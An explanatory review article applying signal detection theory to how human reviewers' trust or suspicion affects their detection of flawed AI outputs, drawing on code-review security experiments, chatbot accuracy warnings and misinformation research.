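# Reviewer stance and the detection of flawed AI outputs

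## What reviewer stance is and how its effect is measured

Reviewer stance is the trust or suspicion that a person brings to a piece of work before judging whether it contains an error. Researchers have studied versions of it in jurors, radiologists and factory inspectors. It matters for artificial intelligence because people now check AI output such as code, medical advice, summaries and exam grades, and AI companies use people's verdicts to train their models. The open question is whether a suspicious reviewer judges AI output more accurately than a trusting one, or only rejects more of it.

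Suppose an AI model summarizes a clinical trial and writes that a drug cut the risk of stroke by 31%, when the trial found 13%. The rest of the summary is accurate and reads well. A reader who trusts the model accepts the summary, while a reader who doubts the model thinks 31% looks too good and rejects it. The summary is a flawed output, meaning one that contains an error by an agreed standard. Rejecting a flawed output is called a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Now suppose the next summary also reports a 31% cut, and the trial did find one. The doubter may well reject that summary for the same reason, and rejecting a sound output is a false alarm. Hits alone therefore can't show that doubt improves reviewing, because a reader could catch every flawed output by rejecting everything unread.

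So a higher catch rate can come from better judgment, a greater readiness to reject, or both, and only the verdicts on sound outputs can show which. If suspicion helps reviewers see flaws, whoever runs the review should encourage it. If it only makes them reject more, they will also discard more good work, and whether the extra catches justify that depends on the stakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, likewise argues that a single accuracy score cannot show whether a judge sees better or has become more suspicious.

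### Where a stance comes from

A reviewer's stance can come from four places. The first is disposition, since some people distrust AI whatever anyone tells them about a particular output. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found that participants who were skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favored automation. The second is instruction, which may be a general warning that outputs may be wrong, without saying where or how, or a directed instruction that names the kind of flaw to look for. The third is the source label, a statement that an AI or a person made the work. *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* includes a randomized experiment on such labels in grading. The fourth is the reviewer's expected error rate, a belief about prevalence (the share of the outputs under review that are flawed), which may come from experience or from a figure that someone gives them.

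In practice these overlap. A label reading "written by AI" may work by raising the reader's expected error rate, and a long run of bad outputs may make a person distrust AI in general. Experimenters can isolate the effects of instructions, labels and error rates by assigning them at random, but they can't assign a disposition. People who distrust AI may also read more carefully or know more about the subject, so a difference between skeptics and enthusiasts may not be due to distrust alone.

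Raters and auditors are especially important reviewers for the safety of AI models. Raters are people whose judgments train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer has a language model write several responses to the same prompt and asks raters to compare or score them. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher predicted ratings. Raters see a tiny fraction of what the model will write, but their habits affect the rest through the reward model. Training therefore rewards any kind of confident error that raters regularly pass and discourages sound but unusual-looking answers that they regularly reject. Developers can correct for some of this by inserting known flaws, called planted errors, to measure how well raters detect them. Auditors inspect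 a model or its outputs for faults and report to a company, a regulator or the public. They may hold up a harmless model by raising a false alarm, or let a faulty one through by missing a fault.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for separating better judgment from readiness to reject. Statisticians and psychologists developed it in the early 1950s. Much of the early work concerned perception, for example having people listen for a faint tone in noise and answer yes or no. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection, jury verdicts, medical diagnosis and industrial inspection among its later uses. When people review AI outputs, the "signal" is a flaw.

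The theory assumes that each output leaves the reviewer with an impression of how wrong it looks, and that these impressions fall on a single scale. Flawed outputs look more wrong on average. But some sound outputs look odd and some flawed ones look fine, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer settles on a cut-off and rejects whatever looks worse than that. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. It measures how well a reviewer tells flawed from sound outputs, whatever their readiness to reject, and at d′ = 0 the reviewer cannot tell them apart at all. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. It measures how much evidence of a flaw the reviewer needs before rejecting: a positive c belongs to a trusting reviewer, and a lower or negative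 c to one who is readier to reject. Both come straight from the hit rate (the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer rejects) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(93.3%) = 1.5 and z(6.7%) = −1.5.

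For example, two reviewers with the same sensitivity (d′ = 1.5) might each review the same 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are flawed.

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flaws caught (of 100) | Sound outputs rejected (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 1.5 | +0.75 | 50% | 6.7% | 50 | about 60 |
| Skeptical | 1.5 | −0.75 | 93% | 50% | 93 | 450 |

The skeptical reviewer catches nearly twice as many flaws but is no better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones. The theory predicts that each reviewer, shown a flawed output and a sound one side by side, would correctly identify the flawed one about 86% of the time.

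Simpler scores can mislead here. The trusting reviewer judges 89% of the outputs correctly and the skeptical one 54%, but a person who accepted all 1,000 unread would get 90% right. If half the outputs were flawed, both reviewers would score 72%. A popular fix is to subtract the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives both reviewers 43 points. But a reviewer with the same d′ and a neutral criterion (c = 0) would have 77% hits and 23% false alarms, a difference of 55 points, and would therefore appear more sensitive than either. Stanislaw and Todorov include this subtraction among the measures that mix sensitivity with bias.

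The confusion has misled people in older fields. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, object that research on vigilance (how well people keep watch for rare events over long periods) has relied largely on single measures, such as the detection rate, that obscure response bias. Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items later in their shifts, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias, which calls for a different remedy than failing eyesight or attention would. They also cite an analysis of jury instructions, which is closer to reviewer stance. The way the instructions define reasonable doubt changes jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

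Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found this kind of shift in an experiment with 290 people and simulated AI assistance. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with no help and others with output from GPT-4 that was right 70% of the time. The signal was therefore a theme, not a flaw in the AI's work. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But the three groups that received AI recommendations needed less evidence before declaring a theme present, with a c 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the unaided group's. A group that received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation stayed close to the unaided one. Knowledge of the task predicted a participant's d′ but had no effect on c, so expertise didn't protect against the shift. Each person made only 20 judgments, so the experiment may well have missed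 a modest change in d′, but the shift in c was clear and would not have shown up in a comparison of accuracy alone.

### How suspicious a reviewer ought to be

Neither the trusting nor the skeptical reviewer is making a mistake as such. The best cut-off depends on prevalence and on what each kind of error costs. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the rule for a person who works without a decision aid and wants the best average payoff. Put in terms of flaws, the reviewer should reject an output when its appearance is at least β times as likely for a flawed output as for a sound one. The best β is the ratio of sound to flawed outputs, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm over the cost of a miss. (The cost of an error here is the gap in payoff between the wrong verdict and the right verdict on the same output.) The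 formulas that Stanislaw and Todorov give for β, c and d′ together imply that ln β = c × d′. Dividing by d′ therefore turns the rule into a criterion:

c = ln[ ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ] / d′

where p is prevalence.

With 100 flawed outputs in 1,000, p is 0.1 and (1 − p)/p is 9. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best criterion is ln 9 / 1.5, or about 1.46, which is much more trusting than the trusting reviewer's c = +0.75. It produces the fewest total errors, even though a reviewer using it would catch only 24 of the 100 flaws and would reject about 12 sound outputs. The trusting reviewer's criterion is best when a miss is about 3 times as bad as a false alarm.

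We can work backwards to find the cost ratio at which the skeptical setting, c = −0.75, is best. Multiplying c by d′ = 1.5 gives −1.125, and e raised to that power is 0.325. Setting 9 times the cost ratio equal to 0.325 gives a ratio of 0.036, so the skeptical setting is best only if a miss is about 28 times as bad as a false alarm.

The skeptic catches 43 more flaws than the truster but rejects 390 more sound outputs. An employer who had to choose between them, and could not retrain either, would therefore do better with the skeptic if a miss does more than 9 times as much harm as a false alarm. Between 9 and 28 times, the skeptic is still more suspicious than ideal but better than the truster. A wrong drug dose or a security hole could easily do more harm than 28 needless rejections, but a ratio of 28 is hard to defend for a rater comparing two pieces of travel advice.

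In *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) build the same trade-off into a broader model of choice under risk. They note that people in experiments do not easily adapt their criterion to the payoffs. Telling reviewers that misses are serious may therefore shift their criterion too little or too far.

The formula also shows how stance can affect c. An expected error rate changes the reviewer's estimate of p, and a source label may do the same by suggesting an error rate. A general warning might raise the estimate or suggest that misses are serious. Each of these gives the reviewer a reason to move c, but these beliefs alone don't make flawed work easier to distinguish from sound work.

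### How suspicion could raise sensitivity

Suspicion can still improve discrimination if it changes what the reviewer does. Hits would then increase without a matching rise in false alarms. A reviewer with d′ = 2.5 could catch the same 93 flaws as the skeptic while rejecting about 143 sound outputs, compared with the skeptic's 450.

A suspicious reviewer might take more time, and a second look averages out some of the noise in the first impression. If the two looks were fully independent, d′ would rise by a factor of √2, from 1.5 to about 2.1. The real gain is probably smaller, because the same person's two looks are rarely independent, and someone who misses a wrong number once tends to miss it again. The evidence on whether extra time helps is mixed. In the word-theme experiment, the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation was the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision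 against 28.9 for the group with a bare recommendation. Benk and Miller found that the slowest group's d′ also improved most between training and test, but there was no overall difference in d′ between groups, so this only hints at a benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, physicians took longer when they had to make an independent assessment, but their oversight of the AI did not improve.

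Suspicion might also help reviewers direct their attention better. A reviewer who suspects the numbers in a trial summary can spend the same few minutes checking them, and summaries with wrong figures will then stand out more. A directed instruction can do the same for a reviewer who doesn't know where to look. Detection improves only for the flaws the reviewer is looking for, and checking the numbers leaves less time to notice that the summary omits a side effect.

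Outside checking probably helps most. A reviewer who runs the code or opens the trial report replaces an impression with much better evidence, and can use suspicion to decide what to check rather than what to reject. If both reviewers in the example checked every output they would otherwise have rejected, and every check gave the right answer, the truster would make 110 checks and find 50 flaws, while the skeptic would make 543 and find 93. Neither would reject any sound output. The skeptic's low criterion would then be a real advantage in telling flawed outputs from sound ones, though it would take about ten extra checks to find each extra flaw. Radiology has a similar procedure, but without the outside evidence. Stanislaw and Todorov report that, after researchers traced part of the disagreement between radiologists to differing response biases, radiologists were told to read all images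 with a low criterion first and then reread the positive ones with a high criterion.

An experiment on skepticism needs to record what reviewers could do as well as what they believed. If participants have a fixed amount of time, no particular flaw in mind and no way to look anything up, skepticism should at most shift their criterion for calling an output flawed.

### Error detection in human oversight

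Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to the human oversight that laws and ethical guidelines call for in high-risk uses of AI. They argue that reliable error detection is crucial to reducing risk, and they count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. They define sensitivity as how well overseers detect errors, and response bias as their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. They group the factors that may affect either one into features of the task, the system and the person. Stance can belong to any of these groups, since it can arise from task instructions, a label on a system or a person's temperament.

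Inaccuracy is easier to judge than unfairness because, as Langer and colleagues stress, scoring a verdict about unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, give the example of a company that sells a system for choosing job candidates and sets minimum selection rates for minority groups as its own test of unfairness. If it is unclear whether the overseer at the firm using the system must accept that test, it is also unclear which rejections count as hits. Researchers have long speculated about how sensitivity and response bias affect people's judgments of whether discrimination has occurred. Jakob (2026), in *Detecting Gender Discrimination*, takes what the abstract calls a first step from such conceptual uses of signal detection theory to empirical analysis.

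*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes catching errors from the more demanding aim of synergy, in which an overseer intervenes on erroneous outputs and trusts the AI when it works well, well enough that the pair outperforms either alone. A low criterion can produce a high catch rate but not synergy, because an overseer who rejects half of all sound outputs discards much of the AI's useful work.

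The distinction matters in practice under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which calls for overseers of high-risk systems to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of testing for compliance. An inspector could work through a checklist, checking, for example, whether anyone has made the overseer aware of overtrust, or researchers could run an experiment to measure whether overseers detect and override bad outputs. An overseer who has merely become readier to reject everything would pass the checklist, and would also pass the experiment unless the researchers included sound outputs and counted how many the overseer overrode.

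### Limits of the theory

The formula for d′ assumes that impressions of flawed outputs and of sound outputs vary equally. This may well be false for AI outputs, because some flaws are glaring and others are nearly invisible, which would widen the flawed curve. Suppose the flawed curve has a standard deviation of 1.25 and the sound curve has one of 1, with the peaks still 1.5 apart. A trusting reviewer with 6.7% false alarms would again have 50% hits and a calculated d′ of 1.5. A skeptical reviewer with 50% false alarms would have 88% hits and a calculated d′ of 1.2. A researcher would then report that skepticism had made the reviewer worse at telling flawed outputs from sound ones, even though the curves were the same in both cases. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the assumption can't be tested with yes-or-no verdicts. Testing it requires graded ratings, say from 1 ("certainly sound")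 to 6 ("certainly flawed"), from which a researcher can calculate the same person's hit and false-alarm rates at several cut-offs.

In a small experiment, a reviewer may catch all ten planted errors, giving a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. Researchers usually move such rates slightly away from 0% or 100%, for instance by adding half a hit and half a false alarm to the counts and one to each number of trials. With few trials, this adjustment can noticeably change the result. An experiment that contains only flawed outputs has no false-alarm rate, so d′ and c can't be calculated even with a correction.

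Accept-or-reject verdicts also capture only part of what reviewers do. The skeptic who rejects the stroke summary because of a figure that is actually correct scores a hit without having found the error. Experimenters can guard against this by asking reviewers where the flaw is. Raters in RLHF often choose the better of two responses instead of judging a single output. This choice involves no criterion, so suspicion that falls equally on both responses cancels out. A rater's stance can then alter the choice only by changing what the rater looks at or checks, or by making the rater more suspicious of one response than the other, perhaps the one that sounds more confident.

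## Reviewers told to look for one kind of flaw: security in code review

Code review is a natural place to test directed instructions. Before a change to a program goes into use, another developer reads it and comments on whatever looks wrong. Reviewers can check whether the code works, is easy to read and is secure, but they tend to leave security out. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 practitioners which issues they focused on, and only 9 mentioned security. Once security came up in the survey, 111 said they always considered it.

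### The experiment

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether simply asking reviewers to focus on security would change what they found. They recruited participants online without revealing the aim and collected 150 usable reviews. Of the participants, 62% were software engineers and 71% had at least three years of professional experience.

Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which let users register for a web service. The code contained two planted vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. First, when a database query failed, the program logged the whole query, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. Second, it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old scrambling algorithm that attackers can now break quickly. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both vulnerabilities.

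The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The control group received an ordinary request to review the code. A second group was also told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and read a definition of a vulnerability. A third group received that request plus a checklist of 22 questions, shortened from a 78-item list by the software security foundation OWASP. The fourth received the request plus a checklist of seven questions tailored to the code.

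| Condition | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Request to focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Request and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Request and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%, and the count fits the column's total of 80.)

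The request alone raised detection of each flaw by at least 40 percentage points. The counts imply that 43 of the 117 instructed reviewers found both flaws, while none of the 33 uninstructed reviewers did.

Braz and colleagues report that instructed developers were "eight times more likely" to detect a vulnerability. That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail. In the control group, 8 reviewers found at least one of the two flaws and 25 found neither, for odds of 0.32. In the three instructed groups combined, 84 found at least one and 33 found neither, for odds of 2.55, about eight times as high. The share of reviewers who found at least one flaw rose only threefold, from 24% to 72%. The abstract describes the result as an eightfold increase in probability, which is impossible because eight times 24% exceeds 100%.

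The ratio for the logged password alone is even less informative, because only one control-group reviewer caught the flaw, and that person worked at a bank whose staff receive warning emails about sensitive data in logs. One success in 33 is about 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 16%. Even at 16%, the instruction would have made a big difference.

A similar experiment from the previous year was less encouraging. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers* (2021), Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues asked freelancers to review code for storing passwords and prompted half of them to think about security. The prompt significantly raised security awareness, yet almost half of all participants wanted to release the insecure code.

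### What an instruction can and cannot fix

After the review, Braz and colleagues revealed both flaws and asked people why they had missed them. For the logged password, the most common answer in the control group was that they had focused on something other than security (nine mentions). One had been reviewing for structure, readability and architecture. In six answers, reviewers said they had overlooked the relevant code, and in four they cited a lack of knowledge. For MD5, the most common answer was a lack of knowledge or experience, with ten mentions, compared with five for attention to other things. Three people said that finding the flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed "there would be some separate security assessment".

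An instruction to think about security can correct misplaced attention and the belief that security is someone else's job, because it makes security the reviewer's job. It is hard to see how it could teach anyone that MD5 is weak. The reviewers' explanations for what they missed fit this. Among people who received the instruction without a checklist, those who missed the logged password mentioned a focus on something else only once, while seven answers from the 16 who missed MD5 cited a lack of knowledge or experience. People gave these explanations after seeing the solution, so the exact counts deserve some caution.

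Experience also mattered when Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers to build part of a web application and told them all to pay attention to security. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, they report that developers with more programming experience wrote significantly more secure code, while access to Google's AI model Gemini made no significant difference.

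The clearest evidence of this limit comes from an earlier test-and-retest study. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people a code change for managing employees' vacations. For 80 of them, it contained an SQL injection, a textbook flaw that lets an attacker slip database commands into an input. For the other 66, the code failed to check a quantity, so that a user could benefit by entering a negative number. In a first review without any mention of security, 65% found the injection and 21% found the missing check. (The paper prints 18% for the second figure, but the count is 14 of 66.)

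The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what type, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the quantity check did. The other 60 still didn't find the flaw in fewer than 150 lines of code. They had every reason to be suspicious, but many apparently didn't know what the flaw would look like. The 20 successes may overstate the warning's effect, since Braz and colleagues had no comparison group that took a second look without it.

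### Why the checklists may have added nothing

Surprisingly, the 2022 checklists didn't help, even though they included questions that pointed towards the planted flaws. One likely reason is that the request to look for security flaws had already focused reviewers' attention almost as much as a checklist could. In fifteen answers, checklist users who found the MD5 flaw said they already knew about the problem.

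A checklist also does little for reviewers who lack the knowledge to answer its questions. One participant who missed MD5 had considered the algorithm during the review and judged it a good choice. A question about the choice of algorithm can't correct that belief unless the reviewer looks up the answer. A few people did, as participants mentioned three times that the checklist led them to outside information, and one person searched Google for how strong MD5 is. A checklist that said MD5 is unacceptable might have worked better. Some participants also read the checklist only after finishing the review, or ignored it.

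The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. The group given the tailored checklist found the MD5 flaw more often than the group given only the request, by 7 percentage points. With 41 people in each group, a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from a 13-point loss to a 28-point gain.

Other research on checklists is mixed. Horizons' *Checklists make for better software* describes a University of Zurich study in which checklists made finding errors more efficient if the task wasn't too complex. For complex changes, a checklist that guided reviewers through the code did not help, and they did better with a simple one that let them find their own way. According to Horizons, the participants had little experience of code review. They may have needed more help than the developers in the security experiment. Braz and colleagues also cite a study in which undergraduates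 detected more problems and reported 50% fewer false positives with checklists than with unguided reading. If that held for security reviews, checklists would increase sensitivity. However, Braz and colleagues cite several other studies in which checklists made no significant difference to the number of defects people found.

### Better detection or more objections?

The 2022 paper doesn't report false alarms. Every participant saw the same flawed code, and the researchers did not count how often people objected to sound parts of it, so d′ and c are unknown.

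Reviewers got credit only for identifying the particular flaw, so rejecting the whole change out of distrust can't explain the result. But instructed reviewers might also have commented more freely on anything related to security, including things that were fine.

Suppose that uninstructed reviewers wrongly object to 1% of the sound passages that resemble the planted flaws. Under the equal-variance model, a lower criterion could by itself raise detection of the logged password from 3% to 46%, but it would also raise those false objections from 1% to about 29%. For MD5, they would rise to about 11%. Both estimates depend on the assumed 1%, and the 29% is especially uncertain because the baseline for the logged password is so low. Still, working developers seem unlikely to object wrongly that often, so a better ability to tell flawed code from sound code probably explains much of the improvement.

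The test-and-retest study has some direct evidence of both effects. Braz and colleagues asked people why they had found the SQL injection only on the second look. In 13 answers, people said they had needed a reminder to focus on security. In three, they said they had noticed the flaw the first time but weren't confident that it was one. The reminder changed what the first group looked for, but only lowered the second group's criterion for calling something a flaw.

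The 2022 design also leaves open how much of the benefit came from naming security. Asking reviewers to focus on security hints that there is a security problem to find, and so may raise their expected error rate. A further group that heard only that the code might contain serious mistakes would have helped to separate the two. (Experiments on general warnings have mostly concerned AI answers, not code.)

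### The cost to flaws not named

The 2022 experiment couldn't show whether focusing on security made reviewers miss more flaws of other kinds, because the researchers had removed the other problems they knew of from the code.

The 2021 code also contained a planted ordinary bug in the handling of an unusual case. In the first review, 76 of the 146 participants found it. Nobody, including the 70 who had missed it the first time, reported it in the second review, after the warning about a vulnerability. The warning may have narrowed their attention, or they may have noticed the bug but not thought it worth reporting, because Braz and colleagues had just asked for a vulnerability. In eight answers, people who missed the quantity check said they had mistaken the bug for the vulnerability they were asked to find.

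*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested how seeing an earlier reviewer's comment affected 85 developers reviewing code. If the comment pointed out a type of bug that reviewers don't normally consider, they were more likely to find another bug of that type. Reassuringly, the experiment found no change in their likelihood of finding other types. But a request to focus on security redefines the reviewer's task, which a comment about one bug does not. The request could well make reviewers miss more flaws of other kinds than the comment does, especially under time pressure, and none of these experiments measured that effect properly.

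### Code written with AI

All of this work concerned ordinary code. Recent studies of AI-written code mostly observe people writing a program with an assistant and reviewing its suggestions as they go. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) asked people to review finished code, but it varied a label that marked parts of the code as AI-generated, not the instruction. The closest evidence on directed instructions for AI-written code therefore comes from programming tasks.

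Developers seem to neglect security here too when nobody tells them to look for it. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only 2 of 14 participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out to them. One noticed that the AI's code would let any user impersonate another by altering a request. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns. The remaining 12 either didn't review for security or were satisfied with vulnerable output.

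For *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (2026), Yardim, Serafini and colleagues hired 80 freelancers in early 2024 to write code for storing passwords. They told half to store the passwords securely and, separately, told half to use an AI tool. They then scored each first submission from 0 to 7 for security. The security instruction raised the average score about as much among people told to use AI (from 0.3 to 3.3) as among the others (from 1.3 to 4.0). A late instruction also worked. When the researchers asked 41 people who had stored passwords in readable form to make them secure, 35 sent in a new version.

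General distrust had much less effect. In Yardim and colleagues' companion study of 21 students, 14 said they didn't trust AI suggestions about security, but only two of the 21 checked every piece of AI code before using it.

Some people accept insecure code even after a specific warning. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, gave freelancers an assistant rigged to recommend MD5, the same weak algorithm as in the code review experiment. Security prompts, warnings about insecure suggestions and official guidelines all improved awareness. But 32% of those warned that the AI's recommendations were insecure still accepted a weak suggestion. They mistakenly believed it was secure, and many were confident in their choice.

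## Readers warned that an AI answer may be inaccurate

Chatbots commonly warn users in small print that answers may be wrong. The most direct experiment on this kind of warning found a small effect, but a better one than expected. One would expect a general warning, which names no flaw to look for, to lower a reader's criterion and do little for sensitivity. Later work on AI disclaimers has mostly been discouraging.

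### One line of warning

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people in the United States 18 questions each, with answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Six of the answers were genuine, six contained minor fabrications and six contained major ones. For Napoleon's height, for example, the genuine answer gave 5 feet 6.5 inches, the minor fabrication 5 feet 4 inches and the major fabrication 7 feet 2 inches. Different people saw different versions of the same answer, so the results don't depend on some topics being harder than others.

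For 212 participants, every answer came with the line "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", which the researchers modeled on ChatGPT's own warning. The other 207 saw the same material without it. Participants could like, dislike or share each answer, and they rated its accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

The warning lowered the average rating of major fabrications from 2.56 to 2.30 and that of minor ones from 3.29 to 3.13. Genuine answers averaged 3.98 without the warning and 4.00 with it. The difference in the warning's effect across the three types of answer was statistically significant (p = .008) but small, explaining about 1% of the variation in ratings that remained after setting aside the other effects in the analysis (partial eta squared = .01). By the same measure, the type of answer explained 59%.

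Nahar and colleagues count a fabrication as detected if the reader rated it 1 or 2. By that standard, the warning raised detection of minor fabrications from 25% to 32% and of major ones from 48% to 57%. Warned readers still accepted or were unsure about 43% of the major fabrications. Some of the minor ones probably could not have been detected with any warning. A reader who believes the popular myth that Napoleon was short has no reason to reject a height of 5 feet 4 inches, just as the code reviewers who thought MD5 was secure had no reason to object to it.

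The warning also made readers more likely to click "dislike" on fabricated answers. The dislike rate rose from 25% to 30% for minor fabrications and from 44% to 52% for major ones, but stayed at 10% for genuine answers. Likes and shares did not change significantly, and shares barely moved. These clicks matter because developers can use them in training. Nahar and colleagues conclude that warnings don't stop people from liking false answers. That seems too strong, because likes on minor fabrications fell from 55% to 49%, about as much as dislikes rose, and the experiment may have been too small to confirm the drop.

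### Better judgment or more doubt

Readers appears to have discriminated better, since they became harsher on fabricated answers but no harsher on genuine ones. The paper's appendix also gives the share of answers that people rated 3 ("unsure"), so we can check this more closely by calculating hits and false alarms at two cut-offs. The stricter one counts an answer as rejected only if the reader called it inaccurate. The looser one also counts "unsure" as a rejection.

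| What counts as rejection | Group | Genuine answers rejected | Minor fabrications rejected | Major fabrications rejected | d′ (minor) | d′ (major) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inaccurate" only | Control | 8.6% | 25.3% | 48.4% | 0.70 | 1.32 |
| "Inaccurate" only | Warned | 8.0% | 31.8% | 57.4% | 0.93 | 1.59 |
| "Inaccurate" or "unsure" | Control | 27.5% | 49.9% | 72.7% | 0.59 | 1.20 |
| "Inaccurate" or "unsure" | Warned | 27.9% | 54.2% | 77.3% | 0.69 | 1.33 |

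The warned group has the higher d′ in all four comparisons. Under the equal-variance model, false alarms at the stricter cut-off would have risen from 8.6% to about 12% or 13% if the warning had only lowered the criterion, but they fell slightly.

The gains are uncertain because these values of d′ come from pooled percentages and each person gave only six ratings of each type. If one person's ratings tend to be moderately alike, the margin of error on each gain is about as large as the gain, or larger. The reassuring result on genuine answers is also uncertain, because a non-significant change may still be real. At the stricter cut-off, a rough 95% interval for the change in false alarms runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 3.

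A small rise in false alarms would hardly matter in this experiment, where two thirds of the answers were fabricated, but it could matter a lot in ordinary use. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are flawed, 25 in minor ways and 25 in major ways. With the improvement in detection that Nahar and colleagues observed, readers would catch about 4 more flaws. If false alarms rose by just 2 points, readers would also wrongly reject 19 more sound answers. The warning would be worth having only if a miss were at least about five times as bad as a false alarm.

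Another concern is that the main analysis compares average ratings. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) show in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* that the gap between the average ratings of true and false items can grow even when people are no better at telling true items from false ones.

In their simulation, raters use a seven-point scale and have a fixed d′ of 1. The gap between their ratings of true and false items grows from 1.00 to 1.18 points when they become more demanding, and to 2.18 when they instead favor the two ends of the scale. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the gap between genuine answers and major fabrications grew from 1.42 to 1.70, a proportional increase close to that of the more demanding raters. But those raters' average for true items also falls from 4.50 to 2.75, whereas the rating of genuine AI answers in the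 experiment didn't fall. Also, d′ at a given cut-off doesn't depend on how readers use the rest of the scale. So a shift in how people used the scale probably doesn't explain the whole result.

The warning most likely made readers slightly better at spotting fabrications, perhaps by making them read more closely or compare the answers with what they knew. Participants worked online at their own pace, so they had some opportunity to do more than lower their criterion for flagging an answer. Nahar and colleagues suspect the warning worked because their participants were unusually capable, since motivation doesn't help a reader who lacks the relevant knowledge.

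Two features of the design may have made the warning look weaker than it is. The researchers asked everyone to rate accuracy, which itself encourages criticism. According to the paper's ethics statement, participants also knew that the texts were machine-generated and might include false content. If the control group learned this before starting, the experiment measured the effect of a constant reminder rather than a first warning. On the other hand, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to add twists to the fabricated answers, and a model's unprompted errors may well be harder to spot.

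### Warnings about misinformation

Research on news also suggests that general warnings can make people doubt accurate information. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) cites an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

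Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023), in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, tested 1,305 Americans on true headlines alone. Participants read a short article, then rated the credibility of four headlines from 0 to 100. Those whose article warned that misinformation was everywhere found the headlines less credible than a control group that had read about the restoration of a painting. A fact-check of one false article had no such effect, and neither did a message explaining that misinformation is dangerous but only a small part of what people see. Because it used no false headlines, the experiment can't separate sensitivity from criterion, but it does show that a general warning can make people doubt true information.

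*Striking the balance between fake and real* compared ordinary warnings with ones that put the threat in proportion, in an experiment that measured 1,105 Americans' belief in true and false information. It found no overall effect on how well people told the two apart, but under some conditions the warnings lowered belief in misinformation or in accurate information.

The longest-running dispute is about "inoculation" games, which try to prepare people for misinformation by showing them how others produce it. In Bad News, the player spends about 15 minutes playing a fake-news creator who gains followers through tricks such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. In early studies, players rated fake news as less reliable after the game, and researchers took this as evidence that it worked. Several of those studies left true news items out of their main analysis or out of the paper.

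Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed data from five papers on Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, and included the true items. They measured discrimination by the area under the curve, which is roughly the chance that a person rates a random true item above a random fake one (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). In one experiment, 96 people rated news before and after playing Bad News. Their discrimination did not change significantly, going from 0.73 to 0.75, but an index of their readiness to call news false, which can run from −1 to 1, rose from 0.07 to 0.24. A control group that played Tetris showed no significant change on either measure, so Bad News had apparently made people more suspicious of all news.

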